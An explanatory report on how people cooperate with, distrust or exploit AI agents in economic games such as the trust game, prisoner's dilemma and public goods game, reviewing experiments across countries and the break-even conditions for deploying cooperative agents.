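# Deploying groups of AI agents where they depend on human cooperation

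## Why groups of AI agents need people to cooperate

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Collective AI agents are several such agents that succeed or fail together, and they take three forms. In a team, agents have different roles, as when one orders stock for a small shop, another sets prices and another answers customers. In a fleet, such as a company's driverless cars, many machines run the same policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. In a mixed group, agents work with people, as when both draft parts of a project team's report. The smallest mixed group has one agent working among several people.

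All of these depend on people who are free not to help. The cars need other drivers to let them in at a junction, the shop needs customers to pay what they promised, and the project team needs colleagues to do their share. Often each person can gain a little by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. Economists call this a social dilemma.

People resolve many of their social dilemmas with one another, helped by habit, conscience and the prospect of meeting again. Some of these influences may be weaker when the other party is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Many experiments have found a machine penalty, the amount by which people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than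 with one they believe to be human. In some of them, people knowingly took advantage of cooperative machines. Whether this makes a deployment fail depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, which two games from economics describe precisely.

### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a swap. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Each ends with 3 if both hand over their caps, and with 1 if both keep them. If only one hands over a cap, the keeper has two caps, worth 4, and the giver has nothing.

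Game theorists label these payoffs T for temptation (4), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0), and any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets more by keeping the cap whatever the other player does, 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if not. So two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A customer and a shop's AI agent are in much the same position if they agree by message to exchange goods for money and neither can check on the other first. The agent has no use for money or caps, so its payoff stands for the result to whoever deploys it.

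Cooperation is easier when the same players meet repeatedly, because a player can respond to a defection by defecting the next time. That helps a shop with regular customers more than it helps a car that meets a stranger at a junction.

The public goods game is a social dilemma for groups. Each player holds some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. The dilemma arises when the multiplier is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, because each token contributed increases the group's total but returns less than one token to the player who gave it.

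Take three people and an AI agent with 100 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used the same numbers in an online experiment with three people and one programmed player per group. A token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, and a quarter of that, 0.375, comes back to the giver. Each token therefore costs its giver 0.625 and brings 0.375 to each of the other three. A player who puts in c tokens when the whole pot holds C ends with 100 − c + 0.375C. If every player gives all or nothing, and the agent gives all in every case but the top one, the round ends like this:

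| Who contributes | AI agent | Each person who contributes | Each person who does not | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | – | 100 | 400 |
| The AI agent only | 37.5 | – | 137.5 | 450 |
| The agent and one person | 75 | 75 | 175 | 500 |
| The agent and two people | 112.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 | 550 |
| Everyone | 150 | 150 | – | 600 |

Free-riding means sharing in what a group produces without contributing to it. Here, a person always earns 62.5 tokens more by free-riding than by contributing. If only the agent contributes, the group ends up 50 tokens better off than if nobody had, but the agent loses 62.5 tokens while the people gain 112.5 in total.

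An agent that always contributes can also remove most of the people's reason to organise. In a group where no one contributes, moving to full contribution raises each player's payoff from 100 to 150. With the agent in the group, the people already get 137.5 each when they contribute nothing, so full cooperation adds only 12.5.

Real players seldom act entirely selfishly. They usually contribute something, though typically less as the rounds go by, and many practise conditional cooperation, which means they cooperate to the extent that others have. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, how much people gave depended mainly on how much they and the group had given in the previous round. An AI member that contributes might therefore encourage others to contribute, but a few free-riders can lead others to contribute less.

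### Distrust, exploitation and refusal

People who do not cooperate with an AI agent may have quite different reasons. Distrust means defecting because one expects the agent to defect and does not want to be the only one to cooperate. Exploitation means expecting the agent to cooperate and gaining at its expense. Refusal means not dealing with AI agents at all, or barring them from a shared activity.

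A player's defection does not show which of the first two caused it, so experimenters also ask what the player expected the partner to do. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) did this with 402 players of an online prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated 49% of the time with partners labelled as AI and 52% of the time with partners labelled as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But exploitation made up 40.6% of the defections against AI and only 29.5% of those against humans. The method probably overstates distrust, since a player who defected expecting the partner to defect might have defected against a trusted partner too.

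The payoffs contain a parallel distinction. In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a work on cooperation among companies, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) call T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". These terms refer to differences in payoff, not emotions. Both equal 1 in the cap swap. Compensating the victims of cheating lowers fear, as does requiring partners to meet a quality standard. Spreading the word about cheats lowers greed, because they then lose future business. A rule that makes the cheat compensate the victim lowers both.

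People may withhold money from a joint effort because they fear it will fail or because they hope to benefit without paying, and whether a remedy works can depend on which of these it addresses. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) tested two remedies on groups of people deciding whether to contribute. A money-back guarantee protected contributors if the effort failed, while a fair-share rule enforced contributions if it succeeded. In three replications, the guarantee did no better than having neither remedy, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. Dawes and colleagues suggested that a guarantee undermines itself because people who expect it to work also expect others to contribute, which makes free-riding look safe. Players' reported expectations gave this explanation some support, but not enough to account for the whole result.

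An operator who advertises that an AI agent always keeps its word could run into the same difficulty. The promise may win over a distrustful customer, but a customer who wants to exploit the agent already believes the promise and is counting on it. To address exploitation, the agent has to stop cooperating with people who take advantage of it, or someone else has to penalize them. Penalties are a poor remedy for distrust because a fine doesn't make the agent look any safer. A fine may also seem unfair, because earlier research described in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* found that people judge a refusal to cooperate less harshly when it comes from fear than when it comes from greed.

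Fairness and threats are less likely to sway people who refuse to deal with the agents at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which players can also opt out, which gives both of them a fixed payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Someone who opts out never finds out how the agent would have behaved, so neither its fairness nor its threats can make any difference. The remedy has to come before the game starts, and might be a say in whether the agents are brought in at all, a human alternative for those who want one, or better terms for those who take part.

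Milder versions of these failures can occur together. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could strike a deal and leave the third with nothing. Some players were labelled as AI, although people made every decision. In groups with both AI-labelled and human-labelled players, those labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Exclusion from deals accounted for 29% of the gap and worse terms within deals for 71%, so a company that tracked only how often people accepted its agents would have missed most of the loss. However, splitting a fixed sum is not a social dilemma, and leaving a player out of one deal is much milder than refusing to deal with AI.

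### When constant cooperation pays

Suppose an operator deploys an agent that always cooperates. With probability p the person reciprocates and the operator receives R; otherwise the operator receives S. Let O now be the value to the operator of not deploying the agent. Deployment pays when

pR + (1 − p)S > O, which is the same as p > (O − S)/(R − S).

To illustrate with invented numbers, if R = 3, S = 0 and O = 1.2, the threshold is 1.2/3, or 0.4. At p = 0.5 the agent brings in 1.5 per encounter and is worth having, but at p = 0.35 it brings in 1.05 and the operator would do better without it.

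The rule applies to people as well as machines. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) reviews a version that Coleman published in 1990, under which trusting someone is worthwhile when the odds of trustworthy behaviour, p/(1 − p), exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. With the numbers above, the loss is 1.2 and the gain is 1.8, so the odds equal that ratio at p = 0.4.

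Under this rule, whether a machine penalty makes a service fail depends on both the size of the penalty and how far the rate of reciprocation, p, was above the threshold before the change. Suppose people reciprocate half the time with human staff, and replacing the staff with agents lowers that rate by 15 percentage points. This reduces p to 0.35, and a service that was sound now fails. If people had reciprocated 80% of the time with staff, the same penalty would have left p at 0.65 and done no serious harm. The operator can also lower the threshold. A deposit that raises S from 0 to 0.5 lowers it to 0.28, so the service survives at p = 0.35.

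Groups can require more cooperation. In the public goods round above, if each person gives either everything or nothing, an agent that always gives 100 tokens ends with more than the 100 it started with only if at least two of the three people give everything. If each person gives everything with probability p, the agent's expected result is 37.5(1 + 3p), which exceeds 100 when p is above about 0.56.

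James objects that models of this kind take p as given without explaining where it comes from. The objection matters here because p can vary widely. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory against a chatbot running GPT-5.2. Players cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, and in 84% when they could chat once before each series of rounds. The payoffs were R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. If an agent could get 17 by staying out of that game, it would need p above 0.57 to do better by playing and always cooperating. The first rate is below that threshold and the second is well above it. But these rates may overstate how often people would cooperate with such an agent, because the chatbot mostly played tit-for-tat, answering each move in kind, and people might have cooperated less with a partner that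 never retaliated.

### One policy, many agents

Retaliation matters more once many agents share a policy. A driver who finds that one driverless car always gives way has learned the same about every car running that software, and can tell other people. With the illustrative payoffs above, a fleet looks profitable at p = 0.5. If word spreads and p drops to 0.35, it drops for the whole fleet at once, and the operator has no better-treated cars to make up the loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, "their exploitation may become the rule".

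A shared policy has advantages too. One software update corrects every agent, and a fleet can pool its records of who took advantage of its agents, which separate human workers cannot easily do. A reputation for firmness could spread as fast as one for softness. The danger therefore lies mainly in policies that are generous and easy to predict, and it arises only if people can tell what the agents are doing. The players studied by Mutzner and colleagues saw only the group's total contribution, so they had little chance of working out any one member's policy.

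One agent's loss can also affect other agents and people. If a customer talks a shop's sales agent into an unreasonable discount, the purchasing agent has less to spend on stock, and the next customer finds less in stock. In the public goods round, one person who free-rides while everyone else contributes leaves each of the others, including two people, with 37.5 fewer tokens. If those two are conditional cooperators, they will give less next time.

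Simulations by Kitts and colleagues suggest that a loss of cooperation could be hard to reverse. Players on a grid played the prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had done best. For some ranges of payoffs, raising the gain from exploiting others reduced cooperation, and lowering it again did not restore cooperation. People may not copy success so mechanically, and the model has no AI agents, so it only suggests a mechanism to look for.

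The shared-policy argument also rests on reasoning rather than evidence so far. If it is right, exploitation should grow as people gain experience with a fleet, and even people who have never met one of its agents should already know how to take advantage of it. If people instead treat each encounter separately, or stay polite out of habit, a generous fleet could run for years without much trouble. Researchers could test this in traffic with driverless cars and in shops run by AI agents.

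## One-on-one games: people take advantage of cooperative machines

One-on-one games played for money are the easiest way to measure how often people return a machine's cooperation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments, run online with 1,975 people in the United States. Earlier experiments had found a machine penalty, and the researchers wanted to know whether distrust or exploitation caused it.

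Each participant played a single game once, with no chance to talk. Some read that their partner was another participant, and others read that it was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". Most of those facing the AI also read that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as people do. The AI was in fact a simple program that cooperated as often as people had with one another in the same game. If 49% of people had cooperated, the program cooperated with a probability of 49%. A program this simple was enough because participants could not see how their partner had behaved before. They could judge their partner only by the AI label, meaning what the researchers told them about whether the partner was human or AI.

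### Four classic games

In the Trust game, the truster moves first and can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the responder decide the outcome. The responder then chooses whether both players get 70 points or the responder gets 100 and the truster gets nothing.

In the other three games, the players choose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get 30 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 0. Chicken has the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and for defecting on a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome, with 0 for each player, while someone who cooperates with a defector gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each, a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. So a player who defects on a cooperative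 partner gains 30 points in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, but loses 50 in the Stag Hunt.

Karpus and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. Most of the percentages below are based on about 100 people each, but those for responders' choices are based on 73 and 77.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
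|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, as truster | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, as responder | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The machine penalty among responders in the Trust game is 41 percentage points, far too large to attribute to chance. The 13-point penalties in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the label made no difference. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double both values, putting them just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Much of the case therefore depends on the Trust game.

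### Separating exploitation from distrust

If distrust caused the penalty, people should have expected less cooperation from the AI than from humans. They did not in the Trust game or Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, they expected slightly less cooperation from the AI (52%) than from humans (59%), but that difference could easily be chance.

Even taken at face value, that pessimism explains little. Among players who expected their partner to defect, about one in six cooperated, whether the partner was a human (7 of 41) or an AI (8 of 49). Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and only 54% with an AI. Now suppose that people had been as optimistic about the AI as they were about humans, and had otherwise acted as they did. Their rate of cooperation with it would have been

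0.59 × 0.54 + 0.41 × 0.16 ≈ 0.38,

compared with the actual 0.36. Equal optimism would have closed only about 3 of the 13 points. The rest of the gap comes from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected anyway.

In Chicken, a player who expects the partner to defect gets 20 points by cooperating and nothing by defecting. This provides a different check, because distrust of the AI should make players cooperate with it more, but they cooperated with it less.

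These arguments depend on people reporting their expectations honestly, and Karpus and colleagues did not pay them for accurate predictions. Someone who cheats a person may afterwards claim, as an excuse, that they expected to be cheated. If people feel less need for an excuse when they cheat a machine, exploitation of machines will look more common, relative to exploitation of humans, than it is. The same doubt applies to the finding by Bazazi and colleagues that exploitation made up a larger share of defections against AI than of defections against humans. Asking for the prediction before the choice might help, and in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues the order did not affect how often people cooperated.

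The responders' choices in the Trust game show their motive without any need for predictions. By the time they chose, the truster had already cooperated and could do nothing more to them. Responders therefore had no reason for fear (the payoff difference P − S), so taking the 100 points could only be a way of gaining at the truster's expense. A quarter of responders did this to a human, and two thirds did it to an AI. Trusters, who stood to gain if the responder cooperated, took a chance on the AI as readily as on a person.

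One could still object that a truster's move is no favour, because the truster hopes to turn 30 points into 70. A responder may feel they owe nothing to a program that gambled for its own benefit. Karpus and colleagues designed a new game, Reciprocity, to answer this objection, and 326 people played it. The opening player can end the game or pass the decision to a partner. The partner can then end the game or pass the decision back, even though passing it back cannot earn the partner more than ending the game would. If the decision comes back, the opening player chooses either two stars for each player or four for themselves and none for the partner. Each star is worth 50 cents.

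Opening the Reciprocity game makes sense only for someone who expects the partner to be kind, and 91% of people facing an AI opened it, compared with 86% of those facing a human. When the partner was kind and the last decision came back to them, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Only about 50 people with each kind of partner made this last move, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even with human partners, they cooperated less than responders in the Trust game did. One reason may be that the last move in Reciprocity only divides four stars, whereas a responder who takes 100 points in the Trust game also reduces the two players' combined total by 40.

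### Greed or a wish to beat the machine

A player who defects on a cooperative AI gets more money and also finishes ahead of it. People might care about finishing ahead, as they might when playing chess against a computer. Making exploitation less profitable would do little to discourage someone who only wanted to win, so a different remedy would be needed.

The Stag Hunt separates the desire to earn points from the desire to beat the AI. A player who expects the AI to cooperate can beat it by 50 points to 0, but only by giving up the 100 points that cooperating would earn. Of the 79 people who expected the AI to cooperate, 72 cooperated too. In the prisoner's dilemma, where beating the AI also earned a player more points, only 28 of the 52 people who expected it to cooperate did so themselves. Most people who took advantage of the AI therefore seem to have done it for the points.

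The evidence doesn't rule out some rivalry. Winning meant giving up 50 points, or a dollar, which is a lot, so the game can rule out a strong wish to beat machines but not a mild one that acts as a tie-breaker when defection pays anyway. The comparison with human partners is also imprecise. The penalty of about 6 points in the Stag Hunt could be due to chance, but with samples of this size the true figure could also be as large as the 13 points found in the prisoner's dilemma. Among those who expected cooperation, slightly more cooperated with a human (98%) than with an AI (91%). Karpus and colleagues attribute this to people being less sure of their prediction about the AI, which would be a small amount of distrust.

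### What people felt afterwards

People who had exploited an AI reported much less guilt after the last move in Reciprocity than those who had exploited a person. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had reported a similar lack of guilt five years earlier. When American responders in the Trust game are pooled with players of the prisoner's dilemma, guilt averages 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI, on a scale from 0 to 6.

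The difference of 0.8 in reported guilt, which looks small beside the difference in behaviour, probably understates how differently people feel, because the comparison includes only those who cheated. Most responders refused to cheat a person, presumably including those who expected to feel worst about it. Far more people cheated the AI, including many who would not have cheated a person, and they still reported less guilt.

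It is unclear whether the lack of guilt causes the exploitation, because people who have just taken the money may talk themselves out of feeling bad. Karpus and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People may dislike ending up with more than another person but not mind having more than a machine. They may also see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, and a machine's cooperation as merely what its makers programmed it to do. Participants' own accounts partly fit the second explanation, since those who cooperated with the AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with humans were more likely to mention mutual benefit. The researchers reject the idea that people simply treat AI like a rival group of humans. People cooperate less with outsiders mainly because they expect outsiders to cooperate less, and participants did not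 expect this of the AI.

The participants may have been acting reasonably. If a program has no feelings and no one receives its points, leaving 70 points with it wastes money. And if people feel less obliged to repay a machine, as Yasseri and colleagues suggest, they have little other reason to cooperate in a game they play only once.

### Japan and the United States

The participants in the original study were all Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played those games in the original study.

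In Japan, 66% of responders repaid a human's trust and 56% repaid an AI's. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated about as often with AI (42%) as with humans (41%). Japanese responders were less confident than American ones that an AI would trust them (70% against 83%), so greater faith in machines cannot explain their greater generosity. People who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, and the Japanese players felt about as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person.

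Karpus and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. Across the two games, among players in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. That gap could be due to chance, but the researchers calculated that if the true gap was as large as the observed one, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of finding it statistically significant. A modest tendency to exploit machines may well exist in Japan too.

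There is better evidence that the tendency is weaker in Japan, at least in the Trust game, where a direct test of the difference between the countries gave a p-value of 0.006. The same test in the prisoner's dilemma found no clear difference. Timing complicates the comparison, because the Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in 2021, during the pandemic. When Karpus and colleagues repeated Chicken with Americans in 2020 for the original study, they suspected that the pandemic had made the players more cooperative. But Americans who played the Trust game that year still exploited the AI, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

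So the tendency to exploit machines varies by country, and a company can't assume that results from American volunteers will hold in its own market. In the university's announcement, LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025), the researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference between countries. In their article, they are more cautious and call the link a correlation. They add that Japanese players may have cared more about their reputation, or been more inclined to imagine a person who would lose out if the AI did badly.

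### Would a trusting agent have broken even?

Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023), in *In bot we trust?*, also used the Trust game, giving 539 people in Britain the responder's choice with the same payoffs. 58% repaid a human's trust, while 42% repaid a bot's. People who scored higher on a personality scale for honesty and humility repaid more often, but the gap between humans and bots was about the same regardless of personality. People with a favourable view of AI in general did not repay more often, so an operator cannot count on customers who like AI to treat its agents well.

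We can apply the break-even rule from the previous section to the three countries. An AI agent that always trusts receives R = 70 when the responder repays it and S = 0 when the responder does not. If it ended the game at once, it would receive O = 30. Trusting therefore has the higher expected payoff only if p, the probability that the responder repays, exceeds 30/70, or about 43%.

| Country | Repaid a human's trust | Repaid an AI's trust | Average points for a trusting human | Average points for a trusting AI |
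|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% | 53 | 24 |
| Britain | 58% | 42% | 41 | 29 |
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 46 | 39 |

Human trusters earn well over 30 points in all three countries. An AI that behaved in the same way would lose money in the United States, do about as well as by staying out in Britain, and make a reasonable profit in Japan. The American figure comes from only 77 responders, and the range of plausible values, roughly 24% to 45%, just reaches the break-even point. In the British study, everyone received a fixed fee, but a lottery decided who also received their winnings from the game, which could have affected how people played.

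Britain's penalty of 16 points is much smaller than the American penalty of 41, but it still used up the margin because British people repaid humans less often.

### When a real person loses the money

A common reply to these experiments is that people defect against machines only because no human gets hurt. The original study gives this some support, because in the first four experiments Karpus and colleagues did not tell participants what happened to the AI's points, so people could assume the points were worth nothing to anyone. When the researchers repeated the Trust game, they told half the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI, but few people feel sorry for a remote institution that loses a dollar.

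In a laboratory experiment in Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a real person. When players met only once, they were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent, and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

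A person stood to lose whether the partner was an agent or a human, so if only concern for that person mattered, people should have treated both partners alike in single and repeated games. The repeated-game result therefore counts against the reply as a complete explanation. The single-game result is harder to interpret. Knowing that a real person would lose may have removed the penalty that Karpus and colleagues found in the United States, but the experiments also differed in country and setting. Bazazi and colleagues found almost no overall penalty in their prisoner's dilemma either.

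It is unclear why the penalty appeared only with repetition. Players may need several rounds to learn that an agent keeps cooperating and to start counting on it. If so, regular customers could be a greater danger to a predictably generous shop agent than one-time customers. Repetition should still help an agent that retaliates.

Other evidence suggests that the reply is partly right. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an online experiment that varied what 1,198 people were told about a machine's earnings. Participants treated the machine considerably better, and repaid it more, when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. In the simplest task, people decided how much money to send to their partner. They were willing to share almost twice as much when told that a person would receive the machine's earnings as when told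 nothing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. People who were told nothing behaved rather selfishly, and a follow-up with 150 people indicated that they tended to believe whatever suited them.

Upadhyaya and Galizzi note that 132 of 160 studies in one review gave participants no specific information about whether the machine earned anything, and their own experiment gave none either. Such experiments measure how people treat a machine when they can tell themselves that nobody loses. The penalty may be smaller for an agent that visibly works for a particular person, such as the owner of a corner shop, and may be closer to the experimental figures for an agent that seems to belong to no one. But the Spanish result suggests that a human beneficiary will not always remove the penalty.

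### How far the results reach

The stakes were low. An American responder who cheated an AI gained 60 cents, and no one could earn a bonus of more than two dollars. Many everyday favours to machines are similarly small, such as waiting a few seconds for a driverless car, the case that worries Karpus and colleagues most. But a customer who can talk a shop's agent into a large discount has much more to gain. Larger sums would increase the temptation but would also make the loss to the agent's owner harder to ignore, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

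The partners were also anonymous strangers, and in most of the games they met only once. This helps isolate people's motives, but it removes reputation, retaliation and the prospect of future dealings, which are much of what keeps people honest in a workplace or a local shop. The American experiments also excluded nearly half of the people who began them, because they failed a test of whether they understood the game. That makes the remaining choices easier to interpret but less representative of the people an agent would meet.

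The results also depend on what participants believed about their partners. Karpus and colleagues told them truthfully whether they were playing with a human or an AI, and gave those facing the AI a short wait like the one others had while the system found them a human. But the main text of the study reports no check on whether participants believed the description. If some suspected that the "human" was a program, or the "AI" a person, they would have treated the two more alike, and the true penalty would be larger than the measured one. The study could also overstate the penalty, because some participants may have thought that the AI was just a few lines of code and that they were taking money from a research budget. If so, their behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would treat a capable agent doing a real job.

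The human or AI label can also matter less than other information about a partner. In the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, players cooperated 58.6% of the time with partners labelled female and 39.7% of the time with those labelled male. That gap of about 19 points compares with 3 points between humans and AI. Exploitation made up nearly half of the defections against female-labelled partners and less than a fifth of those against male-labelled ones, and it was most common against female-labelled AI. A company that gives its agent a woman's name might therefore get more cooperation overall but also more exploitation.

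Most of these experiments also took place before many people had talked to a capable chatbot, and their programmed partners sent no messages. The results can differ when the partner talks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas run by Anwar and Georgalos, people who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the difference was no longer clear by the last three series of rounds. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, although the latter finding is less certain because so few players ever defected. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

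Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing one another in silence, so their experiment can't show whether talking overcame a machine penalty or there was no penalty to overcome. Some silent games also produce little exploitation. In a prisoner's dilemma that Mutzner and colleagues included in their group experiment, nearly half the players expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, slightly more often with partners labelled as AI. To find out what makes the difference, an experiment would have to vary conversation, repetition and the human beneficiary separately, with human partners for comparison in every condition.

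## Mixed groups: when the AI is one member among several

When a person defects in a group with one AI member, most of the loss falls on other people, whereas in a one-on-one game only the machine loses. In the public goods game with three people and an AI agent, a person who keeps back 10 tokens gains 6.25 and each of the other three players loses 3.75, so the other two people bear two thirds of the harm. A person who would readily take advantage of a machine may hesitate when doing so also harms people.

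Mutzner and colleagues used this game to test whether the machine penalty persists in such a group. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that people would contribute less if one member was labelled as AI.

### A label that made little difference

Each group had three people and a bot, and stayed together for ten rounds. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human, and others that it was an AI. Under each label, the bot followed one of three strategies: giving all 100 tokens every time, matching the group's average from the previous round, or giving nothing. Participants did not know which strategy the bot was using. After each round they saw the group's total and their own payoff, but not what any one member had given.

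The 236 participants behaved much the same under both labels. They gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, the usual decline in this game. On average, people in groups with an AI label gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less per round.

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, so Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 5 tokens in either direction. The data ruled out both that people give at least 5 tokens less with an AI in the group (p = 0.012) and that they give at least 5 more (p = 0.004). The plausible range for the difference ran from about 4 tokens less to 3 tokens more.

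Participants gave about 41 tokens on average, so 5 tokens is roughly an eighth of a typical contribution. In the American prisoner's dilemma run by Karpus and colleagues, the AI label lowered cooperation by 13 points, or about a quarter. A cut of a quarter here would have been about 10 tokens, which the test excludes. But if people simply care less about harm to a machine, the penalty might be smaller in this game, because the AI bears only a third of the harm. A third of the 13-point penalty would be about 4 tokens, a rough guess that lies within the 5-token bound. The penalty in these groups was therefore small or absent, but people may still have cared less about the AI than about a person.

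Mutzner and colleagues did not preregister the test, so nothing committed them in advance to a bound of 5 tokens, and with a bound of 3 the test would have failed. Their analysis also treats the participants as independent, although they came from about 80 groups whose members had been reacting to one another for ten rounds, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported range suggests.

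Some participants may not have believed the label either. Asked afterwards, 44 of them (18.6%) said they had doubted that the group was as described. When Mutzner and colleagues excluded them, the estimated advantage of the human label in their main statistical model grew from 1.1 tokens to 3.1. Disbelief may have been hiding a penalty, but the estimate is so imprecise that the increase could also be due to chance.

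### What people responded to instead

People's contributions depended on what they and the others had given before. Someone who had given 10 tokens more in one round gave about 2.8 more in the next, and when the others' contributions had been 10 tokens higher, people gave about 1.4 more. This response to others' contributions, called conditional cooperation, was about equally strong under both labels. Participants correctly guessed that others gave about 41 tokens, and they thought others expected about 46 from them.

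People gave similar amounts whether the bot gave everything, matched the average or gave nothing, so a generous bot did not noticeably raise or lower what others gave. The bot was one of four contributors to a total that nobody could break down, which may have hidden its strategy. Its strategy also made no difference to how much people gained by free-riding.

An agent that always contributed all its tokens would have lost money, because people gave only about 40% of theirs and it needed them to give about 56% to break even. If three people each give 40 of their 100 tokens, the agent ends with 82.5 and each person with 142.5. An operator can therefore lose money even when people treat its agent the same way they treat one another.

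Confusion about the rules could also explain why neither the label nor the strategy mattered. If people don't understand how contributing affects their earnings, their contributions don't reflect their attitude towards the other players. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most players showed this confusion when their groupmates were computers, and argues that much apparent altruism comes from selfish people who are still learning the game.

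Other researchers dispute this, reporting that very few players misunderstand the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of players in one of those researchers' own experiments got a comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz on the incentives. The participants studied by Mutzner and colleagues had to calculate their income for a typical round before they could play. This shows they could do the arithmetic, but they may not have realized that each token they gave would leave them worse off.

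### When people can single out the AI

An AI member of a group can still be treated worse than the human members. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Each player could see the others' labels and the splits they proposed. When people labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering an average of 3.3 of the 12 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. The gap in earnings did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners.

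Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the AI in their groups may have been protected because most members were human. They point to an earlier experiment in which people who thought all their partners were machines did cooperate less. In the bargaining results, however, the AI label was linked to a larger loss in groups labelled mostly human. Players labelled as AI earned £0.22 less per round than those labelled as human in these groups, and £0.12 less when most of the group had an AI label.

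Different rules may explain the conflict. Two human-labelled players can make a deal that benefits them both at the AI's expense, whereas a common pot pays everyone the same share. So a human majority might protect an AI member when the group shares its gains equally, but harm it when members can choose whom to favour. No experiment has directly compared these two sets of rules.

### A target the group must reach

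Many joint efforts are worth little if the group falls short of its goal. A project team, for example, either finishes its report by the deadline or misses it. Researchers study this with the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a target or risk losing whatever its members kept instead of contributing. They first used it to study cooperation on climate change.

In a common version, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. A player who has given x units in total ends with 40 − x if the group succeeds, and with 0.1 × (40 − x) on average if it fails. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

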